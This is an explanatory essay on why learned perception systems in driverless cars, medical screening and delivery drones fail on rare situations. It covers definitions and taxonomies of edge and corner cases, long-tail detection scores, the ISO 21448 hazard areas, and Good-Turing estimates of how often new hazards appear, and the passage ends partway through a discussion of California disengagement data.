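# Edge cases, rare events and the limits of learned perception in safety-critical systems

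## How learned perception works and where safety depends on it

Learned perception means using models that learn from large collections of examples to recognise what a sensor has recorded, such as a pedestrian in a camera image, a tumour in a scan or an obstacle ahead of an aircraft. These models usually do well on things that were common in their examples but can do badly on rare ones. An edge case is a situation too rare in those examples for the model to handle reliably, though engineers disagree about the term. A single mistake can kill somebody when the model is used in a car, a hospital or an aircraft, whereas a few mistakes in a photo album hardly matter.

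A laser scanner on a car's roof picks up so few points from a stroller that even people struggle to find strollers in the data. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) measured how well detectors handle such objects. They retrained CenterPoint, a well-established detector for laser data, on all 18 kinds of object in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most objects of a class, places them correctly to within a few metres and raises few false alarms. One version of CenterPoint scored 81.2 for adults, but only 0.1 for strollers and 0.1 for children.

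This is a little less alarming than it looks, because laser-based detectors find most objects and locate them precisely. The car would probably have detected the object but labelled it wrongly. Ma and colleagues found that rare objects mostly receive the label of the most common class in their family, with emergency vehicles labelled as cars and police officers as ordinary adults. The label still matters, because a careful driver treats a child at the kerb differently from an adult.

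### Training on an average

A detector is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Before training, people label the examples, typically by drawing a box around each object and recording what it is. The model then produces its own answer for each example, and a second formula, the loss, turns the gap between answer and label into a number: near zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. Training software averages this number over many examples,

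$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the $i$-th example and $\ell_\theta(x_i)$ for the loss on it. The software works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the average falls (this direction is the gradient), makes the nudge, and repeats the whole procedure many thousands of times.

The formula weights every example equally, so common cases dominate the average. In nuScenes, the most common class, cars, has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the least common. Suppose the loss is the usual one for classifiers, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. Then reducing the loss by 0.01 on every car lowers the average as much as reducing it by 16.7 on every object of the rarest class. A reduction of 16.7 is equivalent to raising the probability of the right label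 from one in 18 million to certainty.

Real training is somewhat less lopsided, because a badly wrong answer changes the weights more than a nearly right one and engineers can show the rare examples more often, but the basic difficulty remains. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, start from the same averaged formula and argue that most driving data contain almost no information about safety, because nothing dangerous happens in most driving.

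How much common situations dominate the average loss depends on the training distribution, meaning which situations appear in the training examples and how often. Driving data is overwhelmingly routine. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, for unusual and difficult scenes, such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter. After human reviewers removed false matches, about 0.03% of the driving remained. A low average loss on logs like these is decent evidence about how a model will handle ordinary driving, but very weak evidence about how it will handle rare scenes.

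Developers also define an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they designed the system to work. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025), for instance, listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions its cars could handle, while the company was still preparing for snowier winters. Regulators and developers can further restrict where a system runs. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways and the company suspended interstate driving nationwide.

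A system's design domain can include things its model has not learned. Developers define the domain by broad conditions such as road type and weather, which don't specify everything that may appear on the road. On the Fourth of July, a Waymo car drove over a lit firework, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Any domain that includes American city streets in July includes fireworks, whether or not the training data contained enough examples of them.

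### From sensors to steering

Driverless cars have traditionally worked as a chain of separate stages, starting with the sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how these complement each other. Lidar (the laser scanner) measures shape and distance, cameras capture the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A detector turns these signals into a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. Tracking then links the boxes from one moment to the next into single objects, each with a path and a speed.

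The remaining stages decide what to do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a prediction module that forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a planning module that chooses a safe and comfortable path for the car, and a control layer that converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers like this arrangement because they can debug or replace one stage at a time, but an error in one stage carries over into the later ones. If the detector labels a child as an adult, the prediction module forecasts an adult's movements, and the planner leaves room for those.

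A typical image classifier outputs one probability for each class its designers chose, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Unless the designers included a "none of these" class, the classifier has to divide the full probability among the known classes even when the object belongs to none of them. If the classes are car, adult and barrier, a scooter lying on its side might get 0.6 for barrier, 0.3 for adult and 0.1 for car. A half-hidden real barrier might also get 0.6 for barrier, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them, and the top score for an unfamiliar object can be far higher. Many detectors for laser data score every class separately, as Ma and colleagues note, so all the scores can be low together. But software commonly discards low-scoring boxes, which may remove the scooter from the output altogether.

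Combining laser and camera detections improves the recognition of rare objects considerably. Ma and colleagues paired CenterPoint with a strong camera-based detector, taking positions from the laser and, where the two disagreed, class labels from the camera. The score rose to 45.4 for strollers and 32.1 for children, against 89.2 for adults, but reached only 11.4 for debris. When they replaced the camera detector's output with perfect boxes from the human labels, the average over the rare classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6. Most of the remaining shortfall therefore came from recognising rare objects in camera images, since the laser had already located them well enough.

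An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single learned model that maps sensor data to actions. One such model in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) takes a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command, and outputs a driving action. This design is attractive because separately tuned stages often work poorly together. For example, engineers may tune a detector for a score that has little to do with what the planner needs. The term "end-to-end" is used loosely in practice. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that many of these systems keep a good deal of internal structure, and count as end-to-end because their designers train the parts together for the final driving task.

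Waymo has moved from many small modules to fewer, larger models, but it rejects a pure end-to-end model, from pixels to steering, as a black box whose failures are hard to understand. It adds a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The company is defending its own product, but its concern about inspection seems fair, because without a list of detected objects engineers have nothing to compare with the road. The choice of design probably matters less for rare situations than the debate suggests. An end-to-end model may have no stroller class to get wrong, but it too learns by reducing its average error over recorded driving, where strollers are just as rare.

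### What a missed detection costs

On the road, a perception error can cause harm immediately. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres every second, so if the system misses a child, or recognises one a second late, the car may hit the child before the brakes act. In a driverless car, nobody is at the wheel to correct the mistake.

In medical imaging, the harm from a missed case comes later and is easier to overlook. If a model screening for a cancer present in 5 of every 1,000 patients labelled every scan "healthy", it would be right 99.5% of the time and miss every cancer. The patients with cancer would go home reassured and come back months later, when treatment may do less good. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more tumours but sends more healthy people for biopsies, and Liu and Feng cite rare diseases as a case where keeping both kinds of error low is extremely hard.

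An aircraft that fails to detect an obstacle usually cannot stop, and whatever it hits or drops may land on people below. On 1 October 2025, an Amazon delivery drone flying at about 200 feet struck the boom of a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and a second drone then hit the same crane. According to the federal record in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US aviation investigations, a ground crew had scanned the area for obstructions at 6:58 that morning, before the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. Nobody was injured, but a battery caught fire. Amazon's drone is supposed to detect and avoid obstacles by itself, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). The record doesn't include a cause or what the onboard sensors registered, so a perception failure is only a possibility. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto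 garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that federal regulators are now investigating another Amazon drone, which hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit.

### Accuracy and risk

Safety engineers work with risk, which in its simplest form is frequency times severity, added up over all the ways a system can fail:

$$R=\sum_i f_i\, s_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is how often failure $i$ happens per mile, flight or patient, and $s_i$ is the harm it does. The frequency depends on both how often the situation comes up and how often the system gets it wrong. Average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, however much harm it does.

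Suppose a fleet of cars has a million encounters with objects it should detect. Nearly all involve ordinary things such as parked cars and barriers, where a miss typically means a dented bumper. One in a thousand involves a child in an unusual setting. These figures are invented, and harm is measured in dented bumpers.

| Encounter | Number | Share missed | Misses | Harm per miss | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
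| Ordinary object | 999,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 999 |
| Child in an unusual setting | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 1,000 | 300,000 |

The system detects 99.87% of what it meets, which sounds excellent. Yet the children account for 0.1% of the encounters and 99.7% of the harm. Now let the engineers halve the misses on ordinary objects. Accuracy climbs to 99.92%, and the total harm falls by less than 0.2%. If they halve the misses on children instead, accuracy hardly moves, to 99.89%, but the harm falls by half. A team that steers by average accuracy would choose the wrong project. (The conclusion does depend on the severities. If the rare encounters were with oddly shaped litter, the team could reasonably ignore them.)

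Published scores can hide the same thing. The standard nuScenes benchmark groups adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one pedestrian class, on which CenterPoint scores 87.7. Adults make up most of that class, so the score is almost no guide to how well CenterPoint detects children.

How much risk is acceptable is partly a political question, and automated cars are usually compared with human drivers. A new United Nations regulation requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reported. The United Nations (2026) circulated the text to the parties to its 1958 agreement on vehicle rules, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July 2026. Waymo's cars may already meet that standard for serious injuries. The Star cites the company's own count, which shows 94% fewer such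 crashes than human drivers have. Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. Liu and Feng put the human rate at roughly one fatality per hundred million miles, and Waymo had driven a little over 200 million miles by August 2026, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have produced only about two deaths.

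## What counts as an edge case

Engineers used the term "edge case" long before self-driving cars existed. In the older sense, it means an input at the limit of the range a system should handle, such as the highest temperature at which a brake controller has to work. A corner case combines two or more limits, such as the highest temperature with the lowest battery voltage. If temperature runs along one side of a square and voltage along the other, the single extremes lie on the edges and the combined ones at the corners.

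BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines an edge case as a rare but plausible value of one parameter in a scenario. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more parameter values. Sources differ on whether a corner case falls within the system's normal limits. In the first version of BSI's definition, each value was within the system's capabilities and only the combination was rare, whereas a presentation by Connected Automated Driving (2021), a European information site, placed corner cases outside normal operating parameters. Driving researchers mostly ignore the distinction between edge and corner cases and call any unusual, difficult situation a corner case.

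The older definition suits a machine with a few measurable inputs. Ten inputs have 20 extreme values and $2^{10}=1{,}024$ corners, which an engineer can list. Thirty inputs have more than a billion corners, too many to list in practice. The definition is poorly suited to a camera or a laser scanner. A stroller on a dry street at noon isn't at the limit of anything an engineer would measure, yet CenterPoint's score for strollers was close to zero.

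### Rare in the world

In the driverless-car industry, "edge case" usually just means something odd that rarely happens. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball.

Things can be common on the road and still be missing from a model's training data. Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes an early perception system that his team found had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained on scenes with rain or roadworks, where people wear yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. Road workers in yellow vests are common, and a car that can't detect them is dangerous.

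Many rare things make no difference to a driver, and a disco ball on the pavement is probably one of them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) therefore treats rarity and danger as separate questions, so both typical scenarios and edge cases can be critical. *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of unusual driving scenes, includes a clip only if the odd element clearly changes what the car does, for example by making it brake, yield or wait.

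*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) gave an early formal definition of a corner case, which required an unpredictable, relevant object in a relevant location. A deer in the lane would meet this definition, but one in a field beside the road would not. The problem is that predictability depends on the training data, so a deer in the lane may be unpredictable for a model trained in Manhattan but routine for one trained in Montana.

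### Outside the training distribution

Machine-learning researchers usually define edge cases relative to the training data. They call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different mix of situations than the training examples did. For a model trained only on sunny days, inputs recorded in rain are OOD.

Koopman explains this with a plot. Each training example is a dot, and the dots form two clusters, one recorded on dry days and one on wet days. A new dot between the clusters might be a road still damp after rain. With no examples of damp roads, the model may treat this one as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. A new dot far from both clusters might be a frozen or flooded road, and the model has no nearby examples to extrapolate from. The usual remedy in both cases is to record more driving in the missing conditions.

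A case can also be missing from the training data by chance. Dry roads are occasionally slippery because somebody has spilled oil or sand on them. Such roads belong to the same distribution of dry-day driving that the engineers sampled, but they are so rare that the sample happened to contain none. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by buying a million Powerball tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the chance that the sample includes a winner is roughly 0.3%. Anyone who learned about Powerball from a sample without a winner would conclude that it has no grand prize. An oil spill on a dry road can likewise be absent from the training data without being out of distribution (OOD).

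The boundary of "in distribution" is also vague. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, points out that researchers have to decide what "distribution" refers to for each application. Most define it by the labels, so an input is out of distribution (OOD) if it shows a kind of thing the model has no class for. Others also count familiar things that look different, and then have to decide how different they must look. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives an example in which the brightness of test images changes in steps. At the second step, the classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. It's hard to say whether those images are OOD, and for safety it may be better to ask whether the model can handle them.

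### Under-represented in training

Koopman defines edge cases as things "under-represented (or entirely missing) in the training data", whatever the reason. This definition covers the damp road, the flood, the oil spill and the yellow vest. It also covers ordinary things out of season, such as heavy parkas in summer or an ice cream truck in winter, if they never appear in the recordings.

Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes an earlier paper in which Koopman defined an edge case as a rare situation that still needed specific design attention. Koopman's newer definition describes the relation between a situation and a particular model, rather than the world alone, so the same street can be an edge case for one company's cars and routine for another's.

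Under the old definition, a team could look for edge cases by asking experienced drivers what is unusual, but under the new one it also has to examine its own data, including where and when its cars recorded and which places they avoided. If a team kept its cars away from roadworks for safety, for example, roadworks would become an edge case because they would be missing from its data.

### Familiar parts, unfamiliar whole

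A scene can be an edge case even when the training set contains every object in it. Koopman describes two scenes with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set contains. In the first, the pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the second, a road worker is holding the pole. The car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to the side that reads "slow".

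A detector that outputs a list of boxes could return one person, one pole and one stop sign both for a person holding a stop sign and for a person standing beside a fixed one. The list doesn't show whether the pole is attached to the road or to the person. If a car mistakes the held sign for a fixed one, it will stop briefly and then drive into the roadworks, perhaps towards oncoming traffic in the only open lane. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will wait at the fixed sign for a signal that never comes.

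Other clues help, but each can fail. The worker is probably wearing a high-visibility vest but may not be, and the roadworks may be out of sight around a corner. A detailed map would show where the permanent signs are, but some vehicles don't have one and maps go out of date. School crossings are harder, because a stop paddle means stay stopped only when someone holds it out. A pupil may also have a stop sign printed on a backpack.

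A combination of conditions can be much rarer than any one of them. If three conditions each appear in one scene in a hundred, independently of each other, all three appear together in one scene in a million. A training set of a million scenes would then contain about 10,000 examples of each condition but only about one of all three together. An engineer who counted only the examples of each condition would not notice that the combination was almost absent.

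In about 59% of the follow-up responses to the survey *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), people who test driving systems complained that the available corner cases lacked diversity. One wanted a case that combined high speed, heavy fog, darkness and a sudden encounter with a black animal. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) made some combined cases by adding fog to images from Lost and Found, a collection of obstacles lying on roads.

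Human drivers also meet strange combinations, and often cope by slowing down before they understand why. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed because something felt wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see and would have hit if he had driven between them.

### Sorting the cases

Researchers have tried to classify these situations, partly to decide what to record and test. The best-known scheme sorts them by where in the sensor data the oddity lies. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) uses five levels for cameras, ordered by how hard the oddity is to detect in theory, with the pixel level the easiest. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker,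 Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extends the scheme to lidar and radar and groups the levels into layers.

| Level | What is unusual | Example from Breitenstein and colleagues | Layer in Heidecker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all pixel values | A leaf falls on the windscreen, or the setting sun blinds the camera | Sensor |
| Domain | The general look or layout of the surroundings | A car from continental Europe drives in Britain, where traffic keeps left | Content |
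| Object | A thing of an unfamiliar kind | A bear stands in a residential street | Content |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A storm has blown a tree onto the street, or a demonstration fills it | Content |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer | Temporal |

Heidecker and colleagues split the sensor layer further, into broken hardware and physical effects on working hardware. They also added a method layer for failures that come from the model itself, such as those caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces the examples for each sensor. Black cars can disappear from lidar data, interference can disrupt radar, and a camera system may mistake the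 people on a billboard for real ones. A black car is ordinary for a camera, so the same object can be a problem for one sensor in a vehicle and not for another.

These schemes are useful as checklists, but they depend on someone's idea of what is normal. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly because it contains an unusual number of cars. Schmidt and colleagues object that BMW and Daimler had sold systems that drive by themselves only in traffic jams, and for those cars an empty road would be the anomaly. The British example has the same weakness, because driving on the left is unusual only for a model trained where traffic drives on the right.

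Schmidt and colleagues propose to define a corner case from the training set alone. Let $x$ be what the sensor recorded, $y$ its correct label, and $P_D$ the probability distribution of the training data $D$. The new input is a corner case if

$$P_D(x,y)\approx 0,$$

that is, if the training data contain practically nothing like that input with that label. They then distinguish two kinds. In a semantic case an unknown thing appears in a scene that otherwise looks familiar. In a covariate case the whole image looks different, although everything in it is of a known kind. Cityscapes, a public set of street images, has no bad weather and no aeroplanes. For a model trained on it, a foggy street is a covariate case and an aeroplane on the road is a semantic one.

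Most of the five levels fit this division. Unusual pixels and domains become covariate cases, and unusual objects become semantic ones. Scenes are less clear, because a known object in a strange place is a problem only for a model that has learned where such objects belong. Scenarios fit worst, because Breitenstein and colleagues include some that the model has seen in training but that may still end in a collision, such as overtaking a cyclist. Similarly, no amount of training lets a car see a person hidden behind a trailer before they step out, so the car needs to drive slowly past parked vehicles. Calling such situations edge cases confuses dangers that any driver would face with things that are hard for a model to recognise.

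A list of unusual objects is also little help in deciding what the car should do. The car may need to stop if a vehicle blocks its lane, yield if the same vehicle is in a junction, or steer around it if there is room (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026). *ExceptionDrive*, their test for planning software, therefore groups its 21 tasks by the kind of conflict rather than by object, with families such as sudden emergence and lane blockage.

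The choice of categories affects which scenes researchers collect. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, took most of their dashcam clips from an accident collection with 9,142 videos of collisions and 626 without. They reduced the number of collisions, added near misses and odd but harmless events from social media, and ended with 88 categories. All 88 describe what happened on the road, so they don't show which scenes were rare in a given model's training data.

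### Known and unknown hazards

Car makers also have to decide which situations to work on, and an ISO standard gives them a different way to divide these up. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The camera works and the software runs as written, but the system still isn't good enough for the situation. The 2021 draft from ISO gives the example of a system that can't handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. Duplicate hardware is little use against such a weakness because, as the software company itemis notes, a second camera of the same type has the same limits.

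The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a parked car in daylight | Area 4: some harmless oddity that nobody has thought of |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera | Area 3: yellow clothing, before Koopman's team found the problem |

Engineers can recreate an Area 2 scenario, such as low sun, on a test track, measure how often the system fails, and then improve the system or stop the car from driving in those conditions. They can't do this for Area 3 because nobody has described its scenarios yet. They have to search for them by driving, simulating and thinking up scenarios. Each one they find moves into Area 2, so nobody can give a current example from Area 3. Engineers also don't know how many remain. If a long search finds nothing new, there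 may be few left, or they may have searched in the wrong places.

In this standard, "known" means known to people, while Koopman's definition depends on what the model has learned. Engineers know that road workers hold up stop signs. If the training data contain almost no examples, the held sign is an edge case for the model, but it belongs in Area 2 as soon as the engineers recognise the danger. Engineers can therefore foresee some failures that the model had no chance of learning to avoid, which matters when a company explains an accident.

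### The dispute over the label

When an embarrassing video of a robotaxi appears, defenders of the technology often call the situation a rare edge case and ask for patience while the cars learn. Critics reply that it can't be an edge case because it has happened to them. Tech Brew similarly reported that many mishaps, including trouble around school buses, don't count as edge cases because they are relatively common.

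Koopman thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In his view, a school bus can be an edge case because how common a situation is for people has no bearing on whether the model has learned it. But calling something an edge case doesn't excuse a failure to handle it. Safety depends on how bad the outcome could be, so a system still has to handle a rare event that could kill someone. He also counts a dangerous mistake that happened to hurt nobody as a safety problem, because a fleet that keeps making such mistakes will hurt someone if it drives enough miles.

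A company that says its model had rarely seen something may be telling the truth, but it may still be at fault for putting that model on the road.

Koopman's definition also has a weakness. He claims that whenever a driverless car makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has by definition met an edge case. He expects objections, and a good one is that if every error proves the training was too thin, thin training doesn't explain any particular error. Errors also come from ambiguous images, wrongly labelled training examples and planner bugs. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021) avoids the problem by openly defining corner cases as inputs that produce unexpected or incorrect behaviour, which is consistent but only renames failures.

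It is also too easy to describe a failure in a way that makes it look rare. CenterPoint fell well short of a perfect score even on adults, who are plentiful in nuScenes. A defender of the definition could say that the missed adults were unusually far away, bending down, or half behind a van. That may be true each time, but nobody could have used it to predict the misses.

The definition becomes useful once engineers measure representation before they see the errors. They could rank situations by how well the training data cover them, then test whether failures are more common in the poorly covered ones. The nuScenes results are a rough version of this test, because the number of labelled strollers was recorded before anyone scored a detector on them, and scores for rare classes were far lower. The results also suggest that a near-zero probability is too strict a threshold, since the data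 included strollers and CenterPoint still detected them poorly.

Counting labels works only for categories that somebody thought to label, which leaves out most of Area 3. The formula from Schmidt and colleagues needs no list of categories, but taken literally it makes almost every new photograph a corner case, because the training set contains no exact copy. In practice, software has to estimate how many training examples are close to the new one, and someone has to choose what "close" means. The two stop-sign scenes show why that choice is difficult. A photograph of a held sign may differ from one of a fixed sign only in a few pixels where the pole meets the ground, so a measure of overall similarity would probably group it with thousands of fixed signs and classify it as well represented in the training set.

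## Why more exposure does not exhaust the rare cases

Companies usually deal with edge cases by driving until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving on. Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary systems in *Software Risk and Autonomy* to show when this works. Both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One has 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once every 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each arising once every 100 billion miles.

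Suppose engineers test each system for a billion miles and permanently fix each kind of rare case the first time it appears. The system with 100 kinds would encounter each one about ten times, so the engineers would almost certainly find them all. The system with 100,000 kinds would encounter only about 1% of them. After roughly 1,000 repairs, it would still encounter an unfixed case every 1.01 million miles, compared with every million before.

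Koopman called this the heavy-tail testing ceiling. A heavy-tailed distribution contains very many kinds of event that are each rare but together too frequent to ignore. Early in testing, nobody could tell which of the two systems they had, because after 10 million miles each would have produced about ten surprises, nearly all of them different.

### The unseen rate

Koopman's comparison is a special case of a simple formula. Suppose that surprises of kind $i$ arrive at random, at an average rate of $r_i$ per mile. The chance that a fleet drives $T$ miles without meeting that kind is $e^{-r_i T}$. Only kinds that the fleet hasn't met can still surprise it, so the expected rate of new surprises is

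$$U(T)=\sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_i T}.$$

This is the unseen rate. For the system with 100 kinds, $r_iT$ is 10 after a billion miles, and $e^{-10}$ is about 0.00005, so the unseen rate falls to one surprise every 22 billion miles. For the system with 100,000 kinds, $r_iT$ is only 0.01, so 99% of the original rate remains.

Real hazards are unlikely to be equally rare. A common assumption is that their rates follow a power law. If the kinds of hazard are numbered from most to least frequent, kind $i$ has rate $r_i=c\,i^{-a}$, where $c$ is the rate of the most frequent kind. With $a=2$, the tenth kind is 100 times rarer than the first, and with $a=1.1$ it is about 13 times rarer. The exponent $a$ has to be above 1, because otherwise the rates of an endless list would add up to infinity.

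After $T$ miles, the fleet has probably met the kinds that arise more often than once in $T$ miles and missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary lies where $c\,i^{-a}=1/T$, which gives $i^*=(cT)^{1/a}$. The unseen rate is then roughly the sum of all the rates beyond the boundary:

$$U(T)\approx\int_{i^*}^{\infty}c\,x^{-a}\,dx=\frac{c\,(i^*)^{1-a}}{a-1}=\frac{c^{1/a}}{a-1}\,T^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

Replacing the sharp boundary with the exact exponential changes the constant factor but not the power of $T$. To halve the unseen rate, the fleet must multiply its exposure by $2^{a/(a-1)}$. The last column below uses the exact constant and starts from Koopman's rate of one surprise per million miles.

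| Exponent $a$ | Exposure needed to halve the unseen rate | Exposure needed to cut it tenfold | Miles per new surprise after a billion test miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 46 million |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 11 million |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times | 1.7 million |

With $a=2$, testing is slow but worthwhile. With $a=1.1$, a billion miles of testing cuts the rate by less than half, and the next halving would take about two trillion miles.

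The same mathematics applies to learning. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a program that memorises the right answer for every item it has seen and fails on every new one. Its error rate is almost the same sum and falls with the same power of the number of examples. Hutter also analysed milder cases. If a fixed number of items are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as in Koopman's system with 100 kinds. If the frequencies shrink exponentially from the most common item to the rarest, the error falls in proportion to $1/T$, so doubling the data halves it.

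A memorising program is a crude model of a neural network, because a network can also be right about cases it hasn't seen. In *How Rare Events Shape the Learning Curves of Hierarchical Data*, Kang et al. (2024) trained deep networks on artificial data generated by rules whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks' errors fell with an exponent of the same form as Hutter's, so slow progress in a heavy tail isn't limited to programs that memorise.

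### Estimating the unseen rate from the record

Engineers can't calculate $U(T)$ directly because nobody knows the rates of the kinds of cases the fleet hasn't encountered. But they can estimate it by counting the kinds the fleet has encountered exactly once.

If surprises arrive at random, the chance of meeting kind $i$ exactly once in $T$ miles is $r_iT\,e^{-r_iT}$. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number met once, $N_1$:

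$$\mathbb{E}[N_1]=\sum_i r_iT\,e^{-r_iT}=T\,U(T).$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the estimate, $U(T)\approx N_1/T$. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is called the Good-Turing estimate because Alan Turing had the idea first. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, using each kind's share of the record as its probability instead leaves no probability for anything outside the record.

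Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles and its log contains 40 kinds of hazard that came up once each. The estimated rate of new kinds is 40 divided by 10 million miles, or about one every 250,000 miles. The number of kinds that came up repeatedly doesn't affect this estimate. A count of 40 would typically vary by about six either way by chance, so the estimate is rough but usable.

The same count distinguishes Koopman's two systems long before a billion miles. After 100 million miles, the system with 100 kinds would have encountered about 63 of them, 37 exactly once. The system with 100,000 kinds would have encountered about 100, nearly all of them exactly once. The estimated rate of new kinds is therefore one every 2.7 million miles for the first system and one every million miles for the second, which matches the formula for $U(T)$.

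This works only if engineers keep logging each kind of situation after they have fixed it. If they log only failures, and every fix works, each kind appears in the log only once. A team with Koopman's 100-kind system would have 100 entries after a billion miles and would estimate a new surprise every 10 million miles, when the true rate is one every 22 billion.

*Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), from Koopman's blog, recommends a simpler measure: how often new edge cases turn up. It warns that a million miles without a new one doesn't mean the team has found them all. If new kinds turn up once every million miles on average, 37% of million-mile stretches will contain none.

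Deciding what counts as one kind of situation is the harder problem. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied Good-Turing reasoning to recordings from wearable motion sensors. The recordings contained 14 kinds of situation when sorted by activity, such as walking or cycling. Dividing these by the tilt of the sensor gave 44 kinds, and dividing them again by how vigorously the person moved gave 78. Each division of the same recordings left more of the kinds with few examples.

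Pal and colleagues also sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code and estimated that about 95% of future admissions would fall under codes with fewer than five examples in the data. This probably reflects the small sample and narrow codes more than anything about medicine, since many neighbouring codes may look alike to a model. The most useful definition of a kind of case is a group of situations that one fix would cover, but engineers often can't know what a fix covers until they try it.

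### What driving data show about the tail

Koopman put a question mark in the title of one of his 2018 slides, "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". There is plenty of evidence that unusual scenes are rare, but much less about how many kinds there are.

The figures for WOD-E2E, Waymo's public collection of unusual driving scenes, are a good example. Xu and colleagues sorted driving logs into 11 categories, including roadworks, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, special vehicles and debris. They searched each category for unusual scenes using both fixed rules and language models that can process images. The rules relied on labels that software had already attached to the recordings, such as each object's position and path.

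Of the 6,391,012 miles Xu and colleagues searched, 6,888 (0.1%) met the criteria. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, roughly 2,070 miles (0.03% of the total). The published collection contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. Xu and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes in several driving datasets from 0 to 100, and WOD-E2E scored well above the others. Such ratings are weaker evidence of rarity than a count of how often the scenes occur.

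About one mile in 3,100 was unusual. Suppose each of the 2,070 unusual miles contained one unusual scene. If every scene was of a different kind, the Good-Turing estimate would be one new kind every 3,100 miles. If the scenes were all repeats of 50 kinds, with about 40 scenes each, no kind would appear just once, so the estimated rate of new kinds would be zero. The 0.03% figure fits either case. The 11 categories are too broad to help us tell which is closer to the truth, because the debris category alone includes both animals and furniture. The search may also have missed objects that the labelling software failed to detect, and the car may handle some unusual scenes well.

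Failure records are more promising, because how a failure rate falls over time depends on the tail. California requires companies that test automated cars with a driver on board to report disengagements, in which the driver takes over from the software. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues counted 5,328 of them in 1,116,605 miles between 2014 and 2016, and attributed 64% to the machine-learning systems. Waymo's rate fell from one disengagement every 1,244 miles in one reporting period to one every 5,170 in the next.

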